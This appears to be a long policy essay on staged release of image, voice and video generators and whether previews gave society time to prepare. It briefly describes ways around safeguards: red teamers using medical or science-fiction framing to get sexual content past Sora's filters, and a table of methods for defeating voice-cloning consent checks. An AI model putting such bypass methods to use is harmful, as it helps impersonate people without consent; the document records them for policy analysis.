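| Stage | Date in OpenAI's later timeline | Date in posts from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Preview for about 200 people | March 2022 | April 2022 |
| Up to 1,000 new users a week | April 2022 | May 2022 |
| Paid beta, eventually for over a million people | June 2022 | Possibly July 2022 |
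| Open sign-up | September 2022 | September 2022 |

OpenAI was most cautious about pictures of people. At first it asked users not to share realistic images that included faces. Later in the preview, it said that it was rejecting uploads with realistic faces and attempts to create likenesses of celebrities and politicians.

OpenAI learned from the early users. By mid-May they had made more than three million images, and OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flagged images as violations, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared, though this leaves out any violations that OpenAI's systems missed. OpenAI also improved its filters for sexual and violent content, refined its monitoring, and used reports of biased images to test a change that made the people in DALL·E's pictures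 more diverse.

Staging the release of DALL·E 2 achieved what OpenAI wanted for its own product. By September, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL·E, and OpenAI said that what it learned from them had made open sign-up possible. Critics agreed that the safeguards worked. The researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew thought OpenAI had behaved irresponsibly overall, but they knew of no clear case in which anyone had got DALL·E 2 to make particularly offensive images. Users who tried to get around the filters often lost their accounts.

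### How Stable Diffusion ended the lead time

A month before DALL·E 2 opened to everyone, a competitor, the London startup Stability AI, made those safeguards much less important. It had funded Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could run on a good home graphics card. The *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* listed DALL·E 2 among the work the company had drawn on.

Stability AI also staged its release, but briefly. More than 10,000 people tested the model through a chat server, and on August 10, 2022, according to ActuIA, the company announced that it would give the model to about 1,000 researchers. Somebody then leaked the weights, 12 days after Stability AI first let people use the model online, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper notes that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.

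On August 22, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights itself. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, explained that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described a license that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and an adjustable filter for unwanted images. Casper and colleagues pointed out that users could also switch the filter off, and people were soon using the model to make sexual images of real women.

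Wide access to realistic image generation therefore came a little over four months after the DALL·E 2 preview began. OpenAI kept its waiting list for another month, which protected its own service from misuse, but anyone with suitable hardware could already generate realistic images elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues blame OpenAI as well as Stability AI. OpenAI had demonstrated DALL·E 2 and published many details of the method, which showed investors and engineers that such a model was worth building. Its long report on the model's risks had almost nothing about other developers copying it, even though some had already imitated one of OpenAI's language models. Casper and colleagues concede that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but think a delay would have made regulation less likely to fall so far behind.

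It is hard to say how much DALL·E 2 sped up the release of Stable Diffusion, because Stable Diffusion's main developers had already published their own research on the underlying technique, latent diffusion. The lead time is also longer if it starts with the first DALL·E, a cruder model that OpenAI's timeline dates to December 2020. That model gave people about 20 months of warning that software would soon generate images on request.

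### A forensic scientist without access

In *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, an interview that KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, published that September, Hany Farid compared three companies' policies. Farid is the image forensics expert whose software the Associated Press had tested in 2007. He said OpenAI had released its generator with careful safeguards, Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with no meaningful ones, and Google had built a generator but refused to release it. Farid's laboratory had Stable Diffusion running within an hour, but Google had refused his request for access to study its generator's images for forensic purposes, citing the risk of misuse.

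Farid, whose job is to expose fakes, raised the same objection as Cohen. Google, out of caution, withheld its generator from both Farid and potential abusers, while Stability AI released its generator to both. Farid praised OpenAI's precautions and did not conclude that open release was better, but he said that the "lowest common denominator" was what counted, and that it now had no rules.

A company can give defenders access without giving it to everyone, as OpenAI did with its four GPT-2 partners and with the outside researchers who tested DALL·E 2 before its launch. But the company decides who counts as a defender. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board that would choose who gets early access during a staged release. The board would also help researchers who might otherwise soften their criticism for fear of losing access. If Google had agreed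 to take part, such a board could have overruled its refusal.

### The unprotected periods

Both cases fit the formula U = S + d − A, where work on a defense starts in month S and takes d months, and wide access begins in month A. For text, month 0 is February 2019. Researchers were working on detectors by May at the latest, so S is 3. In August 2025, month 78, Jabarian and Imas published the first of the audits described above in which a detector had very few false alarms and a high detection rate, so d is 75 months. The detector may have reached that standard earlier, which makes 75 an upper estimate.

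| Defense and case | A | S | d | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector, with GPT-2 as it happened | 6 | 3 | 75 | 72 |
| Text detector, if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full at once | 0 | 3 | 75 | 78 |
| Text detector, if nobody had published a copy of GPT-2 | 9 | 3 | 75 | 69 |
| Text detector, counting wide access from ChatGPT | 45 | 3 | 75 | 33 |
| University assessments that AI cannot easily complete | 45 | 45 | 48 or more | 48 or more |
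| A two-year defense against fake images, with DALL·E 2 | 4 | 0 | 24 | 20 |

On these figures, staging shortened the unprotected period for text by six months at most, from 78 months to 72. Even that gain may not have protected many people, because OpenAI found almost no misuse of GPT-2 in 2019. If wide access is counted from ChatGPT instead, which better reflects when people were exposed to serious misuse, the unprotected period was still nearly three years.

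The row on universities is the example of a late start. If they began to change their assessments only when ChatGPT came out, the 45 months of warning did not help them. Individual teachers and departments may have started earlier, but the 2026 research suggests that universities are still far from finishing these changes.

For images, month 0 is April 2022. OpenAI had filters in place before open sign-up, so its product had no unprotected period of the kind the formula measures, though some misuse surely got through. The last row of the table applies to fakes from any source, and its 24 months are an assumption. As in the earlier example, a rival released the capability at month 4, so even a newsroom or legislature that started work on the day of the preview would have finished 20 months after Stable Diffusion came out.

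## Voice cloning, withheld by one company and sold by others

DALL·E 2 was public for about four months before people could download a rival, but when OpenAI previewed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, in March 2024, other companies had already been selling voice cloning for about a year. With the preview, OpenAI called for an end to voice login at banks, policies to protect people's voices, public education and better tracing tools. It then withheld voice cloning from general use for 21 months, so the record since 2024 is a good test of whether a demonstration makes people prepare.

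### What OpenAI held back

According to OpenAI's June 2024 account, Voice Engine had already been powering ChatGPT's voice feature since September 2023 and a speech service for developers since November, both using voices based on recordings by professional actors. The preview concerned only the ability to add a new voice. OpenAI had been demonstrating the prototype to senior policymakers in several countries since the summer of 2023, so some governments had about nine months' more warning than the public.

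OpenAI originally planned to give the cloning tool to 100 developers on March 7, 2024, and had already set prices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The company postponed the launch and published the preview three weeks later instead.

The few partners with access had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI described how doctors in Rhode Island had used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor. The doctors took the voice sample from a video the patient had made for a school project. Withholding the tool delayed helpful uses like this one as well as harmful ones.

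### A product already on sale

ElevenLabs, which generates voices for audiobooks and videos, opened its cloning service to the public in early 2023. That February, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*, the journalist Joseph Cox uploaded five minutes of his own speech to a free version of the service and played the resulting voice to the telephone system of Lloyds Bank in Britain. After he adjusted the clone to sound more natural, the system let him in, and he could see his balance and recent transactions.

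If OpenAI's preview counts as month 0 in the formula U = S + d − A, wide access began 13 months earlier, so A is −13. A bank that started replacing voice login on the day of the preview and took two years would have finished after 37 unprotected months. OpenAI could not have given that bank any lead time by withholding its model. Voice cloning was older still, and Shevlane and Dafoe had already cited a fraud that used a synthetic voice in 2020. The preview therefore tests only whether a prominent warning prompts people who ignored earlier warnings to act.

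### Why a voiceprint accepts a clone

Customers of the Irish bank AIB set up voice login by repeating the phrase "My Voice is my Password", as the bank's *What is Voice ID?* explains. On later calls they say it again, and software scores how closely the new sample matches the voiceprint stored at setup. The bank can't insist on a perfect match, because a cold or a noisy street can change the recording.

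A cloning model is built to produce that match. OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts, from which it learned how people with different voices and accents pronounce written text. OpenAI does not train it further on each new speaker. Given 15 seconds of someone's speech and a sentence to read, the model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until the result sounds like that person reading the sentence. The sample can be short because the model has already learned how speech works in general and needs only the features that distinguish one voice from another, which are much the same features that a voiceprint records.

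AIB has every customer say the same phrase, so an attacker can have a voice clone read it out without first discovering a secret. Customers also can't replace a copied voice the way they can a leaked password. Banks can add software that checks for signs of synthetic speech, but they must keep updating it as the generators improve.

### What banks did with the warning

In February 2024, before OpenAI raised the problem, the American Bankers Association's magazine reported that criminals had used cloned voices to get into accounts, and that voice was becoming known as one of the most vulnerable biometric checks (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

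Some banks were still adopting voice authentication. About two months after OpenAI's preview, the Bank of Ireland announced that it would add the technology as part of an upgrade to its telephone and customer systems costing more than €34 million, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. The bank expected better protection against fraud and shorter waiting times.

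One regulator did give the advice OpenAI wanted. In October 2024, New York State's Department of Financial Services told the companies it supervises to consider avoiding voice verification because of deepfakes. The guidance imposed no new requirement.

On July 22, 2025, Altman complained to regulators and bankers at a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns of AI Voice Fraud Crisis in Banking* quotes him calling it "a crazy thing to still be doing". Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, reports that he also said the technology existed whether or not OpenAI released it, and that some bad actor was going to release it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank supervisor, replied that this might be something they could think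 about partnering on. Lichtenberg took her reply as a sign that the Fed was ready to act, but she did not commit the Fed to anything.

Suppliers of call-center software have since made opposite decisions about voice login. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) reports that Amazon stopped taking new customers for its voice-login service in May 2025 and set May 20, 2026, as the end date for existing ones. This looks like what OpenAI had asked for, but Amazon pointed its customers to another voice-security company, and a consultant quoted in the article blamed the closure on Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026), an August notice to customers, schedules the general launch of voice login in the company's call-center product for September 15, 2026. Clients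 can make the voice check safer by combining it with one-time passwords and personal questions, but the passwords are optional.

The fraud blog Scamicide's *Banks Are Wrong* (2026) criticized many banks in February for still offering voice verification and calling it safe. It gave no count, so most banks may have stopped relying on a voice alone. But OpenAI's first request was still unmet in places two and a half years later, even though banks could have met it without inventing anything.

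This supports Altman's view that people ignore demonstrations, but it also counts against his alternative of wide release. ElevenLabs had released its product to everyone, and Cox had used it to get past a real bank's security a year before the preview. If wide release were enough to make institutions adapt, Bank of Ireland probably would not have been buying voice authentication in 2024. Banks probably still use voice login because it saves them money and time on every call, while the losses from cloning have so far been small, hard to recognize or absent at most banks.

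### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of households received a recorded call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and encouraged them not to vote in the primary. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the political consultant Steve Kramer admitted arranging the call and said he did it to warn people about the technology. Kramer had allegedly hired a street magician to make the clone. He was then working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden and denied knowing about the plan.

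The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, adopted a ruling on AI voices 12 days after the call and published it on February 8. The ruling applies the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bans most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. Congress had not defined "artificial", but in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. Callers who use one therefore need consent and must identify themselves at the start of the message. According to Fortune (2024), penalties can exceed $23,000 a call, and recipients can sue for up to $1,500 for each unwanted call.

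The FCC could act so fast because it only had to interpret an existing law. No legislature had to vote, and nobody had to build or install anything. No one who had commented on the question opposed the FCC's conclusion.

The FCC had also done most of its work on the ruling before the robocall. On November 16, 2023, it opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls and stated that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. Attorneys general from 26 states wrote in support on January 16, five days before the New Hampshire call. The process took 11 weeks, and the robocall seems to have hurried the last step. *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the ruling came only a week after the commission called for such regulation in a statement.

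The ruling came seven weeks before OpenAI's public preview, so the preview cannot have caused it. OpenAI's private demonstrations to policymakers might have helped, but the ruling contains no sign of them. The FCC's examples of harm came from voice cloning that was already in use. It cited news reports about the robocall and about scammers who imitated people's relatives.

The ruling had little to do with Kramer's punishment. The FCC fined him $6 million, and its chair said in a statement that the fine was based on a separate law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, because he had faked the number the calls appeared to come from. He could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A state jury later cleared Kramer of every criminal charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted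 to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

If the ruling counts as a working defense, people were unprotected against robocalls with cloned voices for about a year, from early 2023 to February 2024. The ruling protects against campaigns and businesses that authorities can identify and fine. It is unlikely to stop gangs that phone grandparents and pretend to be a grandchild in trouble, because they are already committing fraud.

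### Who owns the sound of a voice

OpenAI's second request was for policies to protect people's voices. American law already gave famous people some protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used an imitation of her voice. But such rules varied by state, and many concerned the commercial use of a celebrity's identity.

Tennessee's governor signed the ELVIS Act, the best-known state law on cloned voices, on March 21, 2024, eight days before the preview. The state had long protected a person's name and likeness from unauthorized commercial use, and the act added the voice, including simulations of it. The music industry had pushed for the law after AI imitations of well-known singers spread online in 2023. California followed in September 2024 with two laws about digital copies of performers, an issue in the Hollywood actors' strike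 the year before. One lets performers escape vague contract terms that would allow a copy to replace their work, and the other restricts copies of performers who have died.

U.S. senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would give everyone a right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. In an article about its investigation of cloning tools, the consumer organization Consumer Reports observed that no federal rules specifically addressed AI voice impersonation. The FCC's ruling covers telephone calls but not cloned voices in online videos.

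The second request has therefore made more progress than the first, but OpenAI can claim little credit. Tennessee lawmakers had passed their law before OpenAI made the request, and California performers and their unions had been organizing to defend their income since at least 2023. As with the news photographers of 1900, protection came sooner where a profession wanted it. These laws did less for people whose voices have no commercial value, who are the usual targets of family scams.

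### Warnings to the public and the cost of fraud

For most people, the useful part of public education is the habit of checking who is calling. In *When your voice is no longer proof*, Seth (2026) advises hanging up and calling back on a number already saved in the phone. Seth describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard what he took to be an acquaintance's voice on the phone, asking for money for a relative in hospital. He sent 95,990 rupees within an hour, then called the real acquaintance, who knew nothing about it.

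Tracing tools, the subject of OpenAI's fourth request, would have done little to help the man in Kolkata. OpenAI watermarks Voice Engine's audio, but a person on the phone cannot hear a watermark, and a scammer can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how much money victims lose to voice cloning. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center separated out AI-related fraud for the first time in its report on 2025. According to the trade site PPC Land, the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That was about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the center that year.

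| AI-related fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | Losses |
|---|---|
| All types | More than $893 million |
| Investment scams | $632 million |
| Fraudulent business messages, including AI-written emails and cloned voices | More than $30 million |
| Calls from a supposed relative in distress, with a cloned voice | Just over $5 million |

Only the last line of the table mainly concerns cloned voices, and it makes up well under 1 percent of the total, a surprisingly small share for the scam that officials and journalists mention most often. Cloned voices may also have been used in the investment scams, but the FBI's figures do not separate them from fake videos and other uses of AI. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans.

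The figures depend on victims reporting the crime and realizing that AI was involved, and someone fooled by a good clone may never realize it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the AI totals could be too low. A shaken parent may also blame AI for an ordinary impostor on a bad line, which would inflate the totals. With only one year of data, nobody can tell from these figures whether the warnings of 2024 reduced losses. Other countries often have less data. Seth notes that India, which recorded about 2.8 million complaints of cyber fraud in 2025, has no separate national figure for cloned voices.

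### OpenAI widens access

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced broader access to what it now called Custom Voices. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) presented the product as a way for companies to speak to customers in a distinctive brand voice. Salama did not mention the four requests or argue that society had become readier since 2024. Five months earlier, Altman had told the Fed's conference that some banks were not ready.

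OpenAI still limits cloning from a recording to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales staff, and each organization can create at most 20 such voices. According to its developer guide, OpenAI requires two recordings from the same person. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to the use of their voice, and the other is the sample to copy, which needs at least five seconds of actual speech. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that any broad release should come with a consent check of this kind and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could clone. The guide describes the consent check but does not mention a list.

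Other sellers have usually asked for less. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six services it assessed had no basic safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission. NBC Miami reported that customers of those four, including ElevenLabs, only had to tick a box saying they had the speaker's consent, and could then upload a stranger's voice from TikTok or YouTube. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on the companies' own accounts, and that some companies did not reply. The services may also have changed their checks since.

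xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, entered the market in spring 2026. In xAI's *Custom Voices*, its announcement, the company said that a few seconds of audio were enough and that nobody could use the tool to clone someone else.

| Company | Consent check | How someone might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, 2025 | A ticked box | Tick it falsely |
| Resemble AI, 2025 | A sample recorded live | Play a recording from a computer, as Consumer Reports did |
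| Descript, 2025 | A spoken consent statement | Clone the voice with another service first |
| xAI, 2026 | A passphrase read live, then a comparison of the two voices | Possibly the same |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Approval as a customer, a spoken consent sentence and a matching speaker | Possibly the same, after winning approval |

Like voice login, the stronger checks compare two recordings, so a clone made with a careless company's tool might be able to pass a careful company's check by reading out the consent sentence. There is less reason to try this than to fool voice login, since someone who already has a good clone hardly needs another. How easily a person's voice can be copied depends on the least careful seller.

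xAI's claim that nobody can clone another person's voice also needs qualifying. The company's guide for developers, last updated in October 2026, lets large business customers create a voice directly from an uploaded audio file. As xAI's *Custom Voices* describes this route, the file is the only thing a customer has to supply, though xAI may impose other conditions by contract. The guide sets no minimum length for the recording and recommends at least 90 seconds. It also limits the feature to the United States, except Illinois. xAI does not explain the exception, but since 2008 Illinois has had a law that lets people sue companies for collecting their voiceprints without written consent.

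## Video generators and the case for early exposure

OpenAI previewed voice cloning but held back its release. It demonstrated its video generator, Sora, and began selling it ten months later, while it was still visibly flawed. By the launch of the Sora 2 app in September 2025, Altman and Peebles were defending release as the way to prepare society. One American national election took place just before Sora's first release and another two years later, so any large effects of early exposure should show in the record.

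### Ten months of preview

OpenAI's *Sora*, published on February 15, 2024, showed videos of up to a minute that the model had generated from written descriptions. OpenAI said it was sharing the research early partly "to give the public a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon". The model still made odd mistakes. For example, a person might bite into a cookie and leave no bite mark. OpenAI gave access only to some artists and to red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It promised to consult policymakers and educators around the world, and said it was building a tool to detect videos made by Sora.

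OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), published with the product that December, describes how the company prepared for the release. More than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests. Starting in September, red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations. They found that a medical or science fiction setting made it easier to get sexual content past the filters, and OpenAI added protections. A filter for deceptive election videos caught 98 percent of the offending requests in a test on about 500 artificial prompts.

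This work made Sora safer, but there is little sign that the preview produced defenses outside OpenAI. The detection tool became an internal search system for OpenAI's investigators, so it did not help editors or fact-checkers assess suspicious clips. OpenAI described provenance partnerships with nonprofits and researchers as something to explore in the future. The system card mentions no law, newsroom procedure or school program that the preview had set in motion. Tennessee and California did pass laws on digital copies of people in 2024, but musicians and actors had been campaigning on the issue since 2023.

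The early users also pushed OpenAI toward weaker labeling. Artists said a visible watermark interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one. Those files still carried C2PA metadata, a standard form of provenance data that viewers see only if software displays it.

On December 9, OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers everywhere it offered ChatGPT except the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Wide access to realistic video therefore came at most ten months after the preview. It may have come sooner through other companies. Synthedia's *OpenAI's Sora Text-to-Video Demonstrations are Insanely Good* noted at the time of the preview that Runway, Pika Labs, Stability AI, Meta and TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, had already released or demonstrated video generators, though Sora's clips were unusually long and realistic.

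Google was more cautious at first, as it had been with images. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora*, a guide written while Google's generator Veo was still in private preview, listed Runway as already offering a product for businesses. A newsroom preparing for fake video in 2024 could not have relied on OpenAI's timetable, because another company's generator was already available.

### Sora 2 and its safeguards

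The next step was much larger. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI compared the Sora of February 2024 to GPT-1, its first GPT language model, and said that with Sora 2 it was "jumping straight to" the equivalent of GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT. Sora 2 added synchronized speech and sound effects, and it handled motion better. When a basketball player missed a shot, earlier models might move the ball to the hoop anyway, while in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard.

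This improvement is a problem for the early exposure argument, which treats visible flaws as useful practice. Someone who learned from the first Sora to look for impossible physics learned a clue that the next version was designed to remove. People may have learned something more general, such as that a realistic video can be entirely artificial, but a demonstration could have taught them that too. A jump from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5 would not meet Robert Trager's condition that successive releases should differ little.

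OpenAI launched the Sora 2 app in the United States and Canada on September 30, 2025, free and by invitation. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) lists the safeguards. Users could appear in videos only after recording themselves to prove their identity. They decided who else could use their likeness, and could withdraw that permission and delete any video that included them. OpenAI put a visible watermark and C2PA metadata on every video, and it kept internal tools for tracing images and sound back to Sora. It also tried to block depictions of public figures who had not opted in.

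OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) adds that the company did not accept uploaded videos at launch and restricted photographs of realistic people. It tested the filters on thousands of prompts from people trying to defeat them. The filters stopped between 95.1 and 99.7 percent of the unsafe videos, depending on the category. For prohibited political persuasion the figure was 95.5 percent, so about one video in 22 got through. That is a good result against determined attackers, and ordinary users would have broken the rules less often, but users of a free app can try again when a video is blocked.

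The rule on public figures failed more obviously. Users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. All three men were dead, so they could not have recorded their consent. According to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), OpenAI cracked down only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. The consent checks also did not apply outside the app, so a user who deleted a video from Sora could not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

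### What the complaints changed

Copyright holders also complained. At launch, Jackson reported in *Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video* that they had to opt out to keep users from generating their characters, and that OpenAI was notifying studios and talent agencies. OpenAI abandoned the opt-out policy within days. The table sorts the main changes to Sora by whether they help against fakes from other generators.

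| Change | What prompted it | Protection against other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters for sexual, violent and deceptive videos, 2024 | Red teamers' tests | None |
| Downloads without a visible watermark for paying users, 2024 | Artists' feedback | None, and less protection against Sora's own videos |
| End of the opt-out rule for copyrighted characters, 2025 | Objections from rights holders | None |
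| Limits on videos of dead celebrities and other public figures | Estates and an actors' union | None |
| C2PA metadata on every video, 2024 and 2025 | OpenAI's own plans | Some, if rivals add it too and platforms display it |

The complaints give Altman some support. Studios, estates and actors could watch Sora's demonstrations for 19 months before the release, but the release forced changes that the preview had not. People seem to react more strongly to a product than to a warning. But those who complained directed their demands at OpenAI, which could meet them by changing its own app. The NO FAKES Act, which would cover copies from any source, had not passed by the end of 2025.

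Those who won changes also had lawyers, unions or fame, while a private person shown in a humiliating video had the app's reporting button. AP reported that academics and advocacy groups were worried about nonconsensual images, realistic deepfakes and low-quality AI videos.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it was closing Sora, and it withdrew the product on April 26, less than seven months after launching the app. A spokesperson gave Engadget growing demand for computing as the reason, and said the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world for use in robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power while OpenAI faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google.

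Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that users' videos cost OpenAI $15 million a day. Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) cited industry sources who said Sora had been lagging behind rival models. The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which had planned to license its characters. Disney had also planned to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

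None of these reasons concerns how well society had adjusted, and OpenAI did not say that people were ready or that the app had proved too dangerous. A company that releases a product to help society learn can withdraw it whenever the product loses money, even if society is still learning. Civil society groups objected that the closure offered no redress to people whom Sora videos had already harmed.

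Sora's closure made little difference to the supply of video generators. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Google and xAI had made progress on video and that OpenAI wanted to bring Sora back. Altman had been right that other companies would soon have good video models. He had hoped that Sora would prepare society for them, and elections are one place to check whether it did.

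### Fakes in the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported that 39 of the 78 cases involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and 19 of these seemed intended to improve campaign materials, not to mislead anyone.

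Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also found that one video in the database was made with a hired actor rather than AI.

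Among the false claims it documented about the American election, the News Literacy Project found fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, such fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought the small number of cases could mean that deepfakes were a much smaller problem than expected or that the database had missed many. They noted that other lists had similar counts, including one from the German Marshall Fund with 133 entries since September 2023. Their cost estimate is weaker evidence than it seems. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician who cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall said the job took 20 minutes and cost $1. A few hundred dollars is little to a presidential campaign, but a drop from hundreds of dollars to one matters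 to someone who wants to make a thousand fakes or has a grudge against a school board candidate.

Other assessments of the elections were also reassuring. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods in the last weeks of the campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about the federal response to two hurricanes. But Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that the deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Such hostility would not necessarily show in an election result.

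OpenAI made Sora generally available five weeks after the American election of November 5, 2024. The elections of 2024 therefore tested what people could do with cloned voices, image generators and cruder video tools.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI video had become an ordinary campaign tool in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, kept a list of ads that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI, and the list grew quickly during the year.

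| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | About $20 million |
| September 4 | At least 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |
| After the election | Not reported | $187 million |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The last figure comes from Poynter, a journalism institute, as reported in Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Deck adds that the total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in that election. Because that base is so small, some of the growth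 may come from closer tracking.

About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Many did not imitate a candidate's voice. Examples in Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) featured defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

OpenAI hoped in 2024 that people would use the early Sora to develop norms. If a norm of disclosing AI use had formed, campaigns would have been labeling their AI ads by 2026. In September, 69 percent of the ads on the Wesleyan list carried no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. By October, more than 70 percent of the ads had no disclaimer (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some ads by searching for disclaimers and would have missed many unlabeled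 ones.

In late October, Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covered AI in political ads. This was 32 months after Sora's preview and 22 months after its release. If a national labeling rule counts as the defense, the country had already gone at least 22 months without it. Two of the Wesleyan project's directors, Franz and Ridout (2026), blamed the missing labels on a patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

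Sarah Kreps, who tested GPT-2's news stories in 2019, said in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems". In the same article, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged social media platforms to renew their 2024 election safety commitments. His appeal suggests that some defenses weakened after 2024 while the generators improved.

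AI companies' own safeguards were also patchy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves. So a voter who asked a chatbot whether a clip was real might have got a useless answer.

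### Had voters adapted?

Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that AI ads did not sway voters in the midterms. Republicans sponsored most of the ads but lost up and down the ballot. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had much left to try.

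The Republicans' loss is weak evidence about whether the ads worked. They might have lost by more without the ads, and other influences on voters that year could have hidden a small effect. The result does rule out the more extreme fears, in which a flood of artificial video decides an election by itself.

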